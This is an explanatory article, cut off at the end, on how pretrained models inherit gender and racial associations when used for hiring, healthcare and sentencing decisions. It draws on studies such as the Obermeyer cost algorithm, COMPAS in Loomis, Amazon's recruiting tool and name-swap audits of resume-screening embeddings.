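# Using pretrained models for decisions about people: inherited associations and how to limit the harm

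## How a model trained for one purpose comes to make decisions about people

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that a developer has trained on a large, general body of data so that others can adapt it to their own tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Others match pictures to captions or forecast a number, such as the cost of a patient's care. Employers use such models to screen job applicants, search companies use them to rank profiles in search results, and hospitals use them to help decide which patient a doctor sees first.

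These are consequential decisions, meaning decisions that give or deny a person something important, such as an interview or urgent care. The model's original training usually had nothing to do with them. The developer first trained the model to optimise a quantity called the pretraining objective, and a model that does well on it will have learned many associations, which are statistical links between two features, such as an occupation and a gender. A link between "nurse" and "she" helps a model finish a sentence, but it is a bad reason to move a nursing applicant up or down a list. Researchers disagree about how often such links remain when a model is reused to make decisions about people. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that the links carry over, and their experiments went largely against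 it.

### What each kind of training rewards

Most current language models learn by predicting the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word). The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could follow. The training program then computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the word that did follow. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average penalty.

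Suppose that in the training text "she" follows "The nurse was late because" 80 times in 100, and "he" follows it the other 20. A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69, while one that gives "she" 0.8 and "he" 0.2 has 0.50. The average penalty is −[0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)], where *q* is the probability given to "she", and it is smallest when *q* is 0.8. Training therefore pushes the model towards 80/20, and it would push just as hard towards any other regularity in the text, whether or not that regularity would be a fair ground for hiring someone.

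Women make up 87.3% of American nurses, according to the labour statistics reproduced in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026). But a language model learns from text, where the proportions can differ from those in the workforce. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the public text collection behind the open model OLMo, for sentences that mention an occupation together with a gendered word. Only 28 of 220 occupations leaned female, and even "homemaker", the most female, reached just 84.8%. Before any later training, OLMo's own writing followed those proportions closely but under-represented women slightly more.

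Some models learn to fill gaps instead. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) masked 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random and trained Google's BERT model to recover them from the context on both sides. The penalty is the same as before, but an association between two words now helps prediction in both directions. "Nurse" helps the model restore a missing "she", and "she" helps it restore a missing "nurse", which is uncomfortably close to guessing someone's job from their gender.

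CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learns by matching pictures with captions. Given a batch of N pictures and their N captions, it learns to predict which of the N × N possible pairings actually occurred. It has one network for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item, with similar items close together. Training moves a picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) reports that the original CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs collected from the web. If most of the pictures captioned "nurse" show women, then signs of a woman in a picture are evidence for that caption, and a model that ignored them would pick the wrong caption more often.

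Other models predict a recorded outcome, such as a recruiter's score or a hospital bill, and the penalty is usually based on the gap between the predicted number and the recorded one. Suppose a hospital's recruiters have always given male applicants for nursing posts 65 points and women with the same record 70. If half the applicants are men, a model with no information about gender cannot get its average error below 2.5 points, while a model with that information can get it to zero. Reproducing the recruiters' prejudice therefore lowers the penalty, as reproducing any other pattern in the data would.

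### Four routes from the model to a decision

An employer who wants to rank nursing applicants can use a pretrained model in several ways, which differ in how much of the model they change.

Comparing embeddings takes the least work. The employer converts the job advert and each CV into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, then ranks the CVs by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between a CV's list and the advert's. In a toy version, each list has two numbers, one for clinical content and one for feminine wording. An advert for a nurse is at (0.9, 0.3), with a positive second number because pretraining has placed "nurse" near "she". Two CVs have identical clinical content, but one is at (0.8, 0.2) and the other at (0.8, −0.2). Their similarities to the advert are 0.997 and 0.844, so the CV with more feminine wording ranks first, although nobody set the system up to consider gender.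 Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabelled numbers, so there is no "gender" entry to remove.

Last-layer fine-tuning needs examples of the decision, such as old CVs marked with whether the applicant got an interview. The developer leaves the learned features fixed and trains only the final layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features. If one of those features correlates with gender, and gender helps to reproduce the old decisions, training gives weight to that feature.

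Full fine-tuning changes every layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared it with last-layer training in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on data like the training data, but it could be less accurate on data that differed a lot, because it distorts the features learned in pretraining. In the nurse example, full fine-tuning may weaken the old link to "she", or it may equally build a stronger one from the employer's own files. It also takes little computing time. Devlin and colleagues reported that anyone starting from the pretrained BERT could replicate each of their results in at most an hour on a single cloud processor.

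Prompting adapts a model to a task without changing its weights. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, normally to a model that has been through post-training, the general training after pretraining that makes a language model follow instructions and stated norms. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) prompted fourteen models to act as a hiring manager, gave each one a job posting and one candidate, and required a one-word answer, "yes" or "no". The model is still predicting a word, but that word is now the decision. Because the weights stay fixed, a researcher can compare the model's behaviour with and without the task prompt to see what the prompt alone changes, as Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) do in *Bias after Prompting*.

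Models of this last kind still associate "nurse" with "she". In *ProText* (2026), models that rewrote gender-neutral passages added "she" where the text had "nurse" and "he" where it had "doctor". Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 write short stories about workers of unstated gender. Across its training stages, the odds that a nurse was written as a woman were 7.4 times the odds for an artist. Neither result measures hiring decisions, though. A model that writes "she" in every story about a nurse may still answer "yes" equally often to men and women who apply for a nursing post, and only a test on applications can show whether it does.

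### Why deleting names and pronouns leaves proxies behind

Removing the applicant's name and pronouns before the CV goes to the model helps, but it leaves other proxies in place. A proxy is a feature that indicates another, as a name can indicate race.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations and deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles. They then trained classifiers to predict each person's gender from the remaining text, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation so that occupation alone could not reveal gender. Two of the classifiers were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The most predictive words included "women", "husband" and "mother". Deleting these words would not have removed all the information about gender, because so many ordinary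 words correlate with it to some degree. The paper compares this to orchestra auditions held behind a curtain, where the sound of players' shoes can still reveal their gender.

Pretrained embeddings of CVs also reveal gender. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic CVs, half men's and half women's. For each model, a small network trained on the embeddings and structured facts such as education identified gender 96.9% to 99.5% of the time from the original text and 74.5% to 80.2% of the time after scrubbing. The highest figure after scrubbing came from the larger of OpenAI's two models, possibly because its embeddings carry more detail of every kind.

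In the example of the hospital recruiters, a proxy that is right three times in four would let a model cut its average error from 2.5 points to 1.25. Half of the reduction in error that the model could get by discriminating would therefore still be available after the attribute is deleted.

Scrubbing is still well worth doing. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also trained scoring models on ratings with a deliberate gender bias. Between 19 and 25 of the hundred top-scored candidates were women when the models used the original text, but the less-represented gender held between 40 and 48 of those places when the models used scrubbed text.

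### Basic measures of fairness

Suppose that 120 women and 80 men apply for nursing posts and a model picks 72 of them for interview.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 120 | 80 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Selected | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified and selected | 45 | 22 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 55% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the model selects. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for men it is 30/40, or 0.75. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people that the model selects, which is 45 of 60 qualified women and 22 of 40 qualified men.

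Anyone with the list of applicants and outcomes can work out the first two. The true positive rate requires knowing who was qualified, and in real files the only evidence of that is often someone else's earlier decision. The measure is useful when the label is reliable. For example, one of the classifiers in *Bias in Bios* used biographies to identify people's occupations, and it recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it identified correctly, so a recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would find a smaller share of women than there is in the field.

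None of these rates shows what caused a gap. A matched-pair audit tests for a cause by changing one personal attribute in an otherwise identical case and comparing the model's outputs. For example, an auditor could rerun the 80 men's applications with women's names and pronouns. If eight rejected applications then succeeded and two successful ones failed, the net gain would be six in 80, or 7.5 percentage points. This is the decision effect, the change in a decision caused by changing a personal attribute while the relevant evidence stays the same.

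The men's applications now succeed 37.5% of the time, against 40% for the women's. The remaining 2.5 points could come from proxies elsewhere in the CVs or from real differences between the applicants, and the audit cannot show which. In a similar test by De-Arteaga and colleagues, swapping the gendered words changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions, depending on the classifier. They caution that this shows only what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words, because a person who had lived as the other gender might have written a different biography.

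### Three sources of harm

When a model ranks a nursing applicant lower because of gender, the cause may be its pretraining, the data used for later training, or the choice of what to predict. These causes require different fixes, even though they can produce the same ranking.

Any employer that uses a pretrained model also gets the associations it learned in pretraining. For example, OLMo learned the associations counted in Dolma, its pretraining data, before anyone adapted it for a particular use.

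Later training data can teach the same link from scratch. If an employer's nurses have nearly all been women and it fine-tunes a model on their biographies, those biographies supply the link whether or not the model already had it. Steed and colleagues tested this by replacing a language model's pretrained weights with random ones and then fine-tuning it on biographies. The gaps between "she" and "he" biographies followed almost the same pattern across occupations as in the pretrained version, with a correlation of 0.93. The contents of later data do not always explain the result as clearly. In OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues found that each stage of post-training raised the odds of a female character, up to 3.14 times those of the base model. Yet in the data for the first of those stages, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and mentions of the occupations studied were mostly male.

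A poorly chosen prediction target causes harm even if the model has no pretraining and the data are perfectly balanced. If the hospital's recruiters supplied a million scores, half of them for men, a model trained to predict those scores would still learn to take five points off the men, because the scores are a proxy for suitability and reflect the recruiters' prejudice. A smaller error then means a closer match to that prejudice, so Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys warn that a model with a slightly higher error may be the better one. Their synthetic CVs also come with unbiased scores, which a real employer would not have. Measured against those unbiased scores, the models trained on biased scores and unscrubbed text found 90% to 98% of the men who belonged in the top hundred, and 35% to 47% of the women.

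## Comparing what the model predicts with what the decision needs

A bad prediction target is often the easiest of these faults to find, because people can find it without running the model if they ask what it predicts and insist on a precise answer. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) give the example of a health organisation with a tool that its staff call a "risk engine". The head of the team that uses it says that it predicts risk. Only the supplier's promotional material reveals that "risk" means the patient's medical costs over the next year.

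### Writing down the two targets

Anyone considering a model for a consequential decision should answer four questions in writing before looking at its accuracy.

1. What did the developer train the model to predict? The answer should be a variable in a dataset, such as "total medical spending in the following year". "Risk", "quality" and "fit" are not answers.
2. What should the decision depend on? This needs an answer even if no dataset contains the quantity.
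3. Whose records did the developer use for training, and whom will the model score now?
4. What does the score trigger, at what threshold, and what does a person gain or lose by it?

The next step is to list the kinds of people for whom the trained target differs from the quantity the decision needs. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* recommends keeping a table like the one below for every algorithm in an organisation. The examples are the playbook's, drawn from work with hospitals and insurers, with the last column slightly expanded.

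| Use | What the tool predicts | What the decision needs | Who ends up in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling clinic visits | Any missed appointment | An appointment the patient chose to miss | Patients who could not get to the clinic |
| Preventive care | A disease code on an insurance bill | Onset of the disease | Ill patients whose doctors or hospitals record fewer codes |
| Discharge from hospital | Physical mobility | Ability to live at home without help | Patients with too little money to make up for limited mobility |

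Unexpected predictors can also reveal a mismatch. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes but are signs that someone sees doctors often, so the model could work worse for people who rarely do.

Decisions about whether to intervene often require a prediction of what would happen without the intervention. A child-welfare office deciding whether to investigate a report about a family, for example, needs to know how likely another report is if it does not investigate. Its records show what happened after it made its choice, and in the cases it investigated, the investigation and the services that followed may have changed the risk. A model trained on those outcomes could give low scores to the families that the services helped. *When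 Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) defines the prediction target as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome Y without the intervention, given the facts X about the case. It applies the same definition to healthcare programmes and to job training, where the target is what a jobseeker would earn without the course.

The first question is harder to answer for prompted language models. Their developers trained them to predict the next word and then to follow instructions, not to predict a fact about a particular patient or applicant. A prompt such as "rate this patient's urgency" names a target, but it doesn't show that the answer reflects how urgent the case is. That evidence has to come from tests, including for the language models that some emergency departments are considering.

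### Medical cost as a stand-in for medical need

The best-documented mismatch comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. The team had access, rare for outside researchers, to the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target and to records of the patients' later health. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

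The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

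The researchers then compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same help.

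The algorithm predicted cost reasonably well. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to worse relations between Black patients and the health system. Whatever the causes, any model that predicted cost accurately would underestimate Black patients' need.

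This can happen without any reference to race. Suppose a model predicts next year's cost as $1,000 plus 80% of last year's spending, and the programme has two places.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Spending last year | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $12,000 | $10,600 |
| B | 5 | $8,000 | $7,400 |
| C | 3 | $11,500 | $10,200 |

A and B are equally ill, but B lives far from the clinic, has no car and skips specialist visits. The model gives the places to A and C, whereas a ranking by chronic conditions would give them to A and B. If B keeps missing care, B's bill next year may well be about $7,400, and anyone who checks the model against the bills will conclude that it works.

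*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured variable. Checking the model against need exposes the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimate in two ways how much the right target would change, and readers often confuse the two estimates. The larger one comes from a simulation. The researchers took places from healthier White patients above the threshold and gave them to sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase comes from swapping patients by race and recorded illness, not from a model's predictions, and a model in use has neither the patient's race nor next year's diagnoses.

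The second answer comes from three new models that the researchers trained in the same way, again without race, changing only the target. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs among the top-scored 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
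| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Moving from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The price was a group that accounted for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money and much less to one that runs it to help the sickest. (The baseline is 14.1% here because this cost model is the researchers' own, trained on the hospital's data.)

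The doctors' review did not make up for the bad target either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

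### COMPAS at sentencing

The healthcare algorithm was at least built for the programme that used it. COMPAS, a risk assessment from the company Northpointe, was later used for a different kind of decision from the ones it was designed for. Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently.

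In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a judge's use of risk scores in sentencing. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether the offender went to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation.

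Loomis argued that this violated the right to due process, but lost. The Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score as one factor when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, or set the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

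Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores now had to list these limits and give five warnings:

- Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors.
- The scores rest on group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
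- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.
- The developer intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

The four questions lead to much the same list. The tool predicts reoffending, but a sentence also has to punish and deter, so the Court called the tool "a poor fit" for deciding length or severity. Its scores are based on a national sample instead of Wisconsin's offenders. The score also now affects someone's liberty instead of their treatment plan.

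Wisconsin's own corrections department explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record. That score may help someone plan supervision, but it has no bearing on how much punishment the person deserves. Gender raises the same problem. The Court accepted that COMPAS takes gender into account, because men reoffend more often and ignoring this would make the forecast less accurate. But the fact that other men reoffend does not mean a man deserves more punishment than a woman for the same crime.

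There is little difference between the uses of the score that the Court permitted and those it forbade. If a judge uses the score to help decide that probation would be unsafe, prison is in many cases the only option left. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* expressed doubt that judges could follow the instructions in practice. The ruling also relied partly on the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. If so, the score did no harm in this case, but its purpose is unclear.

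### Amazon's recruiting tool had the right purpose and the wrong examples

Amazon built its abandoned recruiting tool for hiring, although people often cite it as another case of a misused model. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that a team in Edinburgh had been working since 2014 on software that rated applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. It trained them on CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

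By 2015 Amazon realised that its system was not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The system marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the specific terms neutrally, but had no guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways.

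Amazon's tool was trained on the company's past applicants and meant to rate new ones, so neither the purpose nor the population had changed. The fault was in the training examples. Dastin does not report exactly which outcome the models learned to predict, but a pattern drawn from ten years of mostly male CVs is a poor measure of who would do the job well. Asking what variable the models predicted might therefore have caught the problem, which a check for a change of purpose would have missed.

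The project ended partly because of gender bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. This account comes from five anonymous sources. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence that such training data can bias a model, but it only weakly supports the claim that anyone was denied a job as a result.

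### Which mismatches a new target can cure

Changing the target is the right fix when the organisation already has a better measure of what it cares about. The hospital already had its patients' diagnoses and test results, so the researchers could change the target without changing anything else. An organisation can also compare candidate targets without much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records, to choose between the same three targets.

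In other cases the target is right but the records are worse for some groups. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) calls this label measurement bias, and separates it from a "construct gap", where the recorded variable measures something else, such as cost instead of need. More records of the same kind will not help, but new measurements can. One organisation in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* wanted to find diabetics with high blood sugar. Training on all its patients would have treated everyone without a test result as healthy, including people who could not get to a doctor. The organisation instead trained the model only on patients who had taken the test, applied it to the rest, and planned to send home-testing kits to those at highest predicted risk.

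Better labels alone cannot show what would have happened under a different decision. A hospital may want to know how ill patients would become without treatment, but its records show how ill they became with it. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that this gap remains even when the label and the target are the same kind of thing. Closing it requires comparing similar people who did and did not get the treatment, ideally with treatment assigned at random. The care programme has a similar problem. Hospitals want to enrol the patients who will benefit most, but they assume that these are the patients with the greatest need, and predicting need instead of cost does not test that assumption.

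If a new target is unavailable, dropping an input sometimes helps. Where someone lives may have little to do with whether they commit crimes but a good deal to do with whether they get arrested, because police patrol some areas more than others. A model without that input can predict crime better even though it predicts arrests worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also looks at the choice of inputs for care programmes.

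Other mismatches are grounds for rejecting the model, most clearly when the decision depends on something other than a forecast. No dataset records what punishment a person deserves, so retraining could not make COMPAS fit to set the length of a sentence. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases where people care about factors that the predicted outcome does not capture. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes asking whether the prediction task is legitimate when deciding whether to build a model.

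An organisation should also reject a model if every available label reflects the prejudice it wants to avoid. An employer could replace past hiring decisions with supervisors' ratings, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues note that race and gender bias affect those too. Ratings also exist only for people the employer hired. Unless the employer can collect something better, such as results from a work test given to all applicants, it has no sound label to train on. A buyer should also reject a model if the supplier will not say what it predicts, because the buyer then cannot compare that prediction with what the decision needs.

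A model rejected for one decision may still be usable for another. Amazon kept a much reduced version of its recruiting engine for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles, where anyone can check whether the answer is right. Each new purpose needs its own comparison of what the model predicts with what the decision requires, whether or not it brings new legal duties.

### When a proxy is good enough

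An obvious objection is that every target is a proxy. Chronic conditions are a proxy for need, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and even blood test results exist only for people who took the test. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* acknowledges that the variable of interest is never quite identical to what anyone measures. If that were enough to reject a model, nobody could use any model, exam or interview.

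But some proxies are much worse than others, and it is possible to test them. Correlation is the wrong test. Cost and need correlate strongly, and *proxymate* (2026) warns that even a strongly correlated proxy can give systematically biased estimates. A better test uses a second measure of the needed quantity, one that does not share the proxy's main fault, and compares people with equal scores:

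E[H | R = r, group 1] = E[H | R = r, group 2]

Here H is the second measure, R is the model's score and r is a score near the threshold where the decision changes. A proxy is good enough if the two averages are close at that threshold and if switching to another defensible target would select mostly the same people. Cost fails both tests, because the averages were 4.8 and 3.8 conditions and changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected.

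Before seeing the results, the organisation should decide how closely the model's prediction must match what the decision needs, based on what the score triggers. If places are scarce, as in the care programme, every wrong enrolment takes a place from someone who needs it more. If the score only prompts a quick check by a nurse, a needless check does little harm but a missed emergency can be fatal, so the organisation should look most closely at which patients the model misses in each group.

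The test can also show that a proxy is less biased than it looks. Tools like COMPAS usually predict a new arrest, as *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* explains, and many crimes never lead to one. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, note that most research on bias in these tools nevertheless treats arrests as an unbiased measure of crime. In *Estimating the likelihood of arrest from police records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues found that incidents with White offenders led to arrest somewhat more often than those with Black offenders, and that the gap tended to be small once they accounted for the type of crime and for unreported crimes. This gives some reassurance about the incidents they studied, but little about offences such as drug possession, which police mostly discover by searching people.

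It would also have been useful for Amazon to compare how well its hiring model predicted applicants' gender with how well it predicted their job performance. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the intended outcome, from impermissible ones, such as race or gender, and cautions that a model can predict a permissible proxy well and still be highly predictive of an impermissible one. A hiring score that predicts gender better than it predicts any measure of job performance should fail this test, however well it reproduces past decisions.

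All of this requires a second measure. If none exists, the organisation can collect one for a sample of people, as the diabetes programme planned to do with its testing kits. If it cannot, it has no way to show that the proxy is good enough, and it should not use the score to decide who gets care, a job or a prison sentence.

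## Resume screening

Amazon built its recruiting tool from resumes sent to the company. An employer today can instead rank resumes with an embedding model that another company has already trained. The employer supplies no past hiring decisions, so its recruiters' prejudices cannot enter the ranking through them. If the ranking still favours one group, the cause must be the model's earlier training or differences between the resumes.

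### From job description to shortlist

The software ranks the CVs by how similar their embeddings are to the job description's embedding, and passes the top share, perhaps 10%, to a recruiter. The job description often goes into the model with a short instruction, such as "retrieve resumes that satisfy the requirements".

The model produces one embedding for a whole CV, so any word in the CV can shift the score, including the applicant's name and proxies such as a college or a sports club. The shift may be tiny, but it matters near the cutoff. Suppose 200 people apply and the employer keeps 20. If the 20th CV scores 0.712 and the 21st 0.711, a name that adds 0.002 to the 21st CV's score changes which of the two a recruiter reads. It would probably make no difference to an applicant ranked 5th or 100th.

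In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) scored CVs without names against job descriptions. CVs from the matching occupation scored only 0.0437 higher on average than CVs from other occupations, so a name can matter even if it changes the score only slightly.

### Testing names on identical CVs

Wilson and Caliskan then added names. They used three embedding models: E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three are built on Mistral-7B, a language model trained only to predict the next token. Their developers then trained them to place matching texts close together and other texts farther apart. GritLM's training also included more next-token prediction, and SFR's started from E5.

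The 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions came from public datasets and covered nine occupations: chief executives, marketing and sales managers, other managers, human resources workers, accountants, engineers, secondary school teachers, designers and sales workers. At the top of each CV, the researchers put a first name and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. The first name came from one of four lists of 20, for Black women (such as Latisha), Black men (Demetrius), White women (Kristine) and White men (Brent). The models read at most the first 1,300 tokens of a CV, so a long CV could lose some of its later content but not the name.

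Every CV entered the pool once with each name. For teachers, the smallest group, 20 CVs and 80 names made a pool of 1,600. For each job description, the researchers kept the 10% of CVs most similar to it, averaging similarity over ten wordings of the instruction. They used a chi-square test to measure how far the selected CVs departed from an equal split between the groups. A difference counted as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

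| Names compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37% |
| White male and White female | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White female and Black female | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Black female and Black male | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White male and Black male | 100% | 0% | 0% |

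These percentages are shares of tests. White names were selected significantly more often in 23 of 27 tests (85.1%), and female names in three (11.1%). (The 8.6% and 6.3% in the top row do not correspond to whole numbers of tests.) The percentages don't measure the size of any group's advantage, because the difference needed for significance depends on how many CVs a test covers. With 160 selected CVs, a split of 93 to 67 is just enough, while with 16,000, a split of 50.8% to 49.2% is enough. An employer who wants to know how many people would lose an interview needs the selection rates.

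In the table, male names came out ahead more often overall, but female names came out ahead more often within each race. These results would be hard to reconcile if the table reported the size of each advantage. They can both hold because it counts tests, and a narrow win counts the same as a large one.

The chi-square test also treats each selected CV as independent evidence, although the same names appear on every CV. A few unusual names can therefore make many tests significant.

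The results were most lopsided between Black and White men, with White men's names favored in all 27 tests. Comparing applicants only by gender or only by race would have hidden how much of the disadvantage fell on Black men. But the list of 20 Black men's names includes Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, so some of the effect may come from an association with religion or national origin. American law also forbids discrimination on those grounds, but an employer looking for the cause would need to separate their effects from that of race.

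Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat White and male as a general default instead of matching each group to its usual occupations. Inherited stereotypes about particular jobs do not seem to explain the results. Female names came out ahead only for engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers. They never came out ahead for human resources jobs, although women hold 76.5% of those jobs and 15.4% of the engineering jobs.

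It is less clear whether that default comes from pretraining. All the tests that favoured Black names involved E5, and all those that favoured female names involved GritLM. The three models share the same pretraining, so these differences must come from the later training. The pattern they share could come from Mistral-7B, but showing that would require comparing models before and after the later training, as researchers have done for prompted hiring models.

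### Rare names and short CVs

The finding about race depends heavily on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appear in Dolma about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names, to match the ratio of White to Black people in the United States. They then repeated the tests with White names that were about as common in Dolma as the Black names. Black names came out ahead in 51.9% of these tests and White names in 22.2%.

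This suggests that much of the apparent preference for White names is a preference for common names. That preference still comes from the training text, and a Black applicant can still miss an interview because the model has rarely encountered their name. An employer who wants to predict what will happen to real applicants should test names as common as theirs, but testing whether a model reacts to race itself requires Black and White names that are equally common.

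Matching names by frequency is also hard. Mistral's training data is secret, so counts from Dolma can only approximate how often the model saw each name. The counts also include every other use of the word. The White lists include May, Hope and Grant, and the Black women's list includes Kenya, all words that a model has mostly seen used as something other than first names.

When the researchers cut each CV to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%. The whole increase came from tests that favoured female names. For race, the share favouring White names fell to 62.9% and the share favouring Black names rose to 33.3%. A name makes up more of a short document, so it may matter more for applicants with little experience to list, though real CVs are longer than these.

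### When a line break matters as much as a name

Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, studied a two-stage hiring system in which an embedding model selects CVs and a language model summarises them for a recruiter. They used 525 synthetic CVs, 1,175 CVs from a public dataset, and 154 LinkedIn job adverts. They added names to the CVs from lists of 100 for each of the same four groups.

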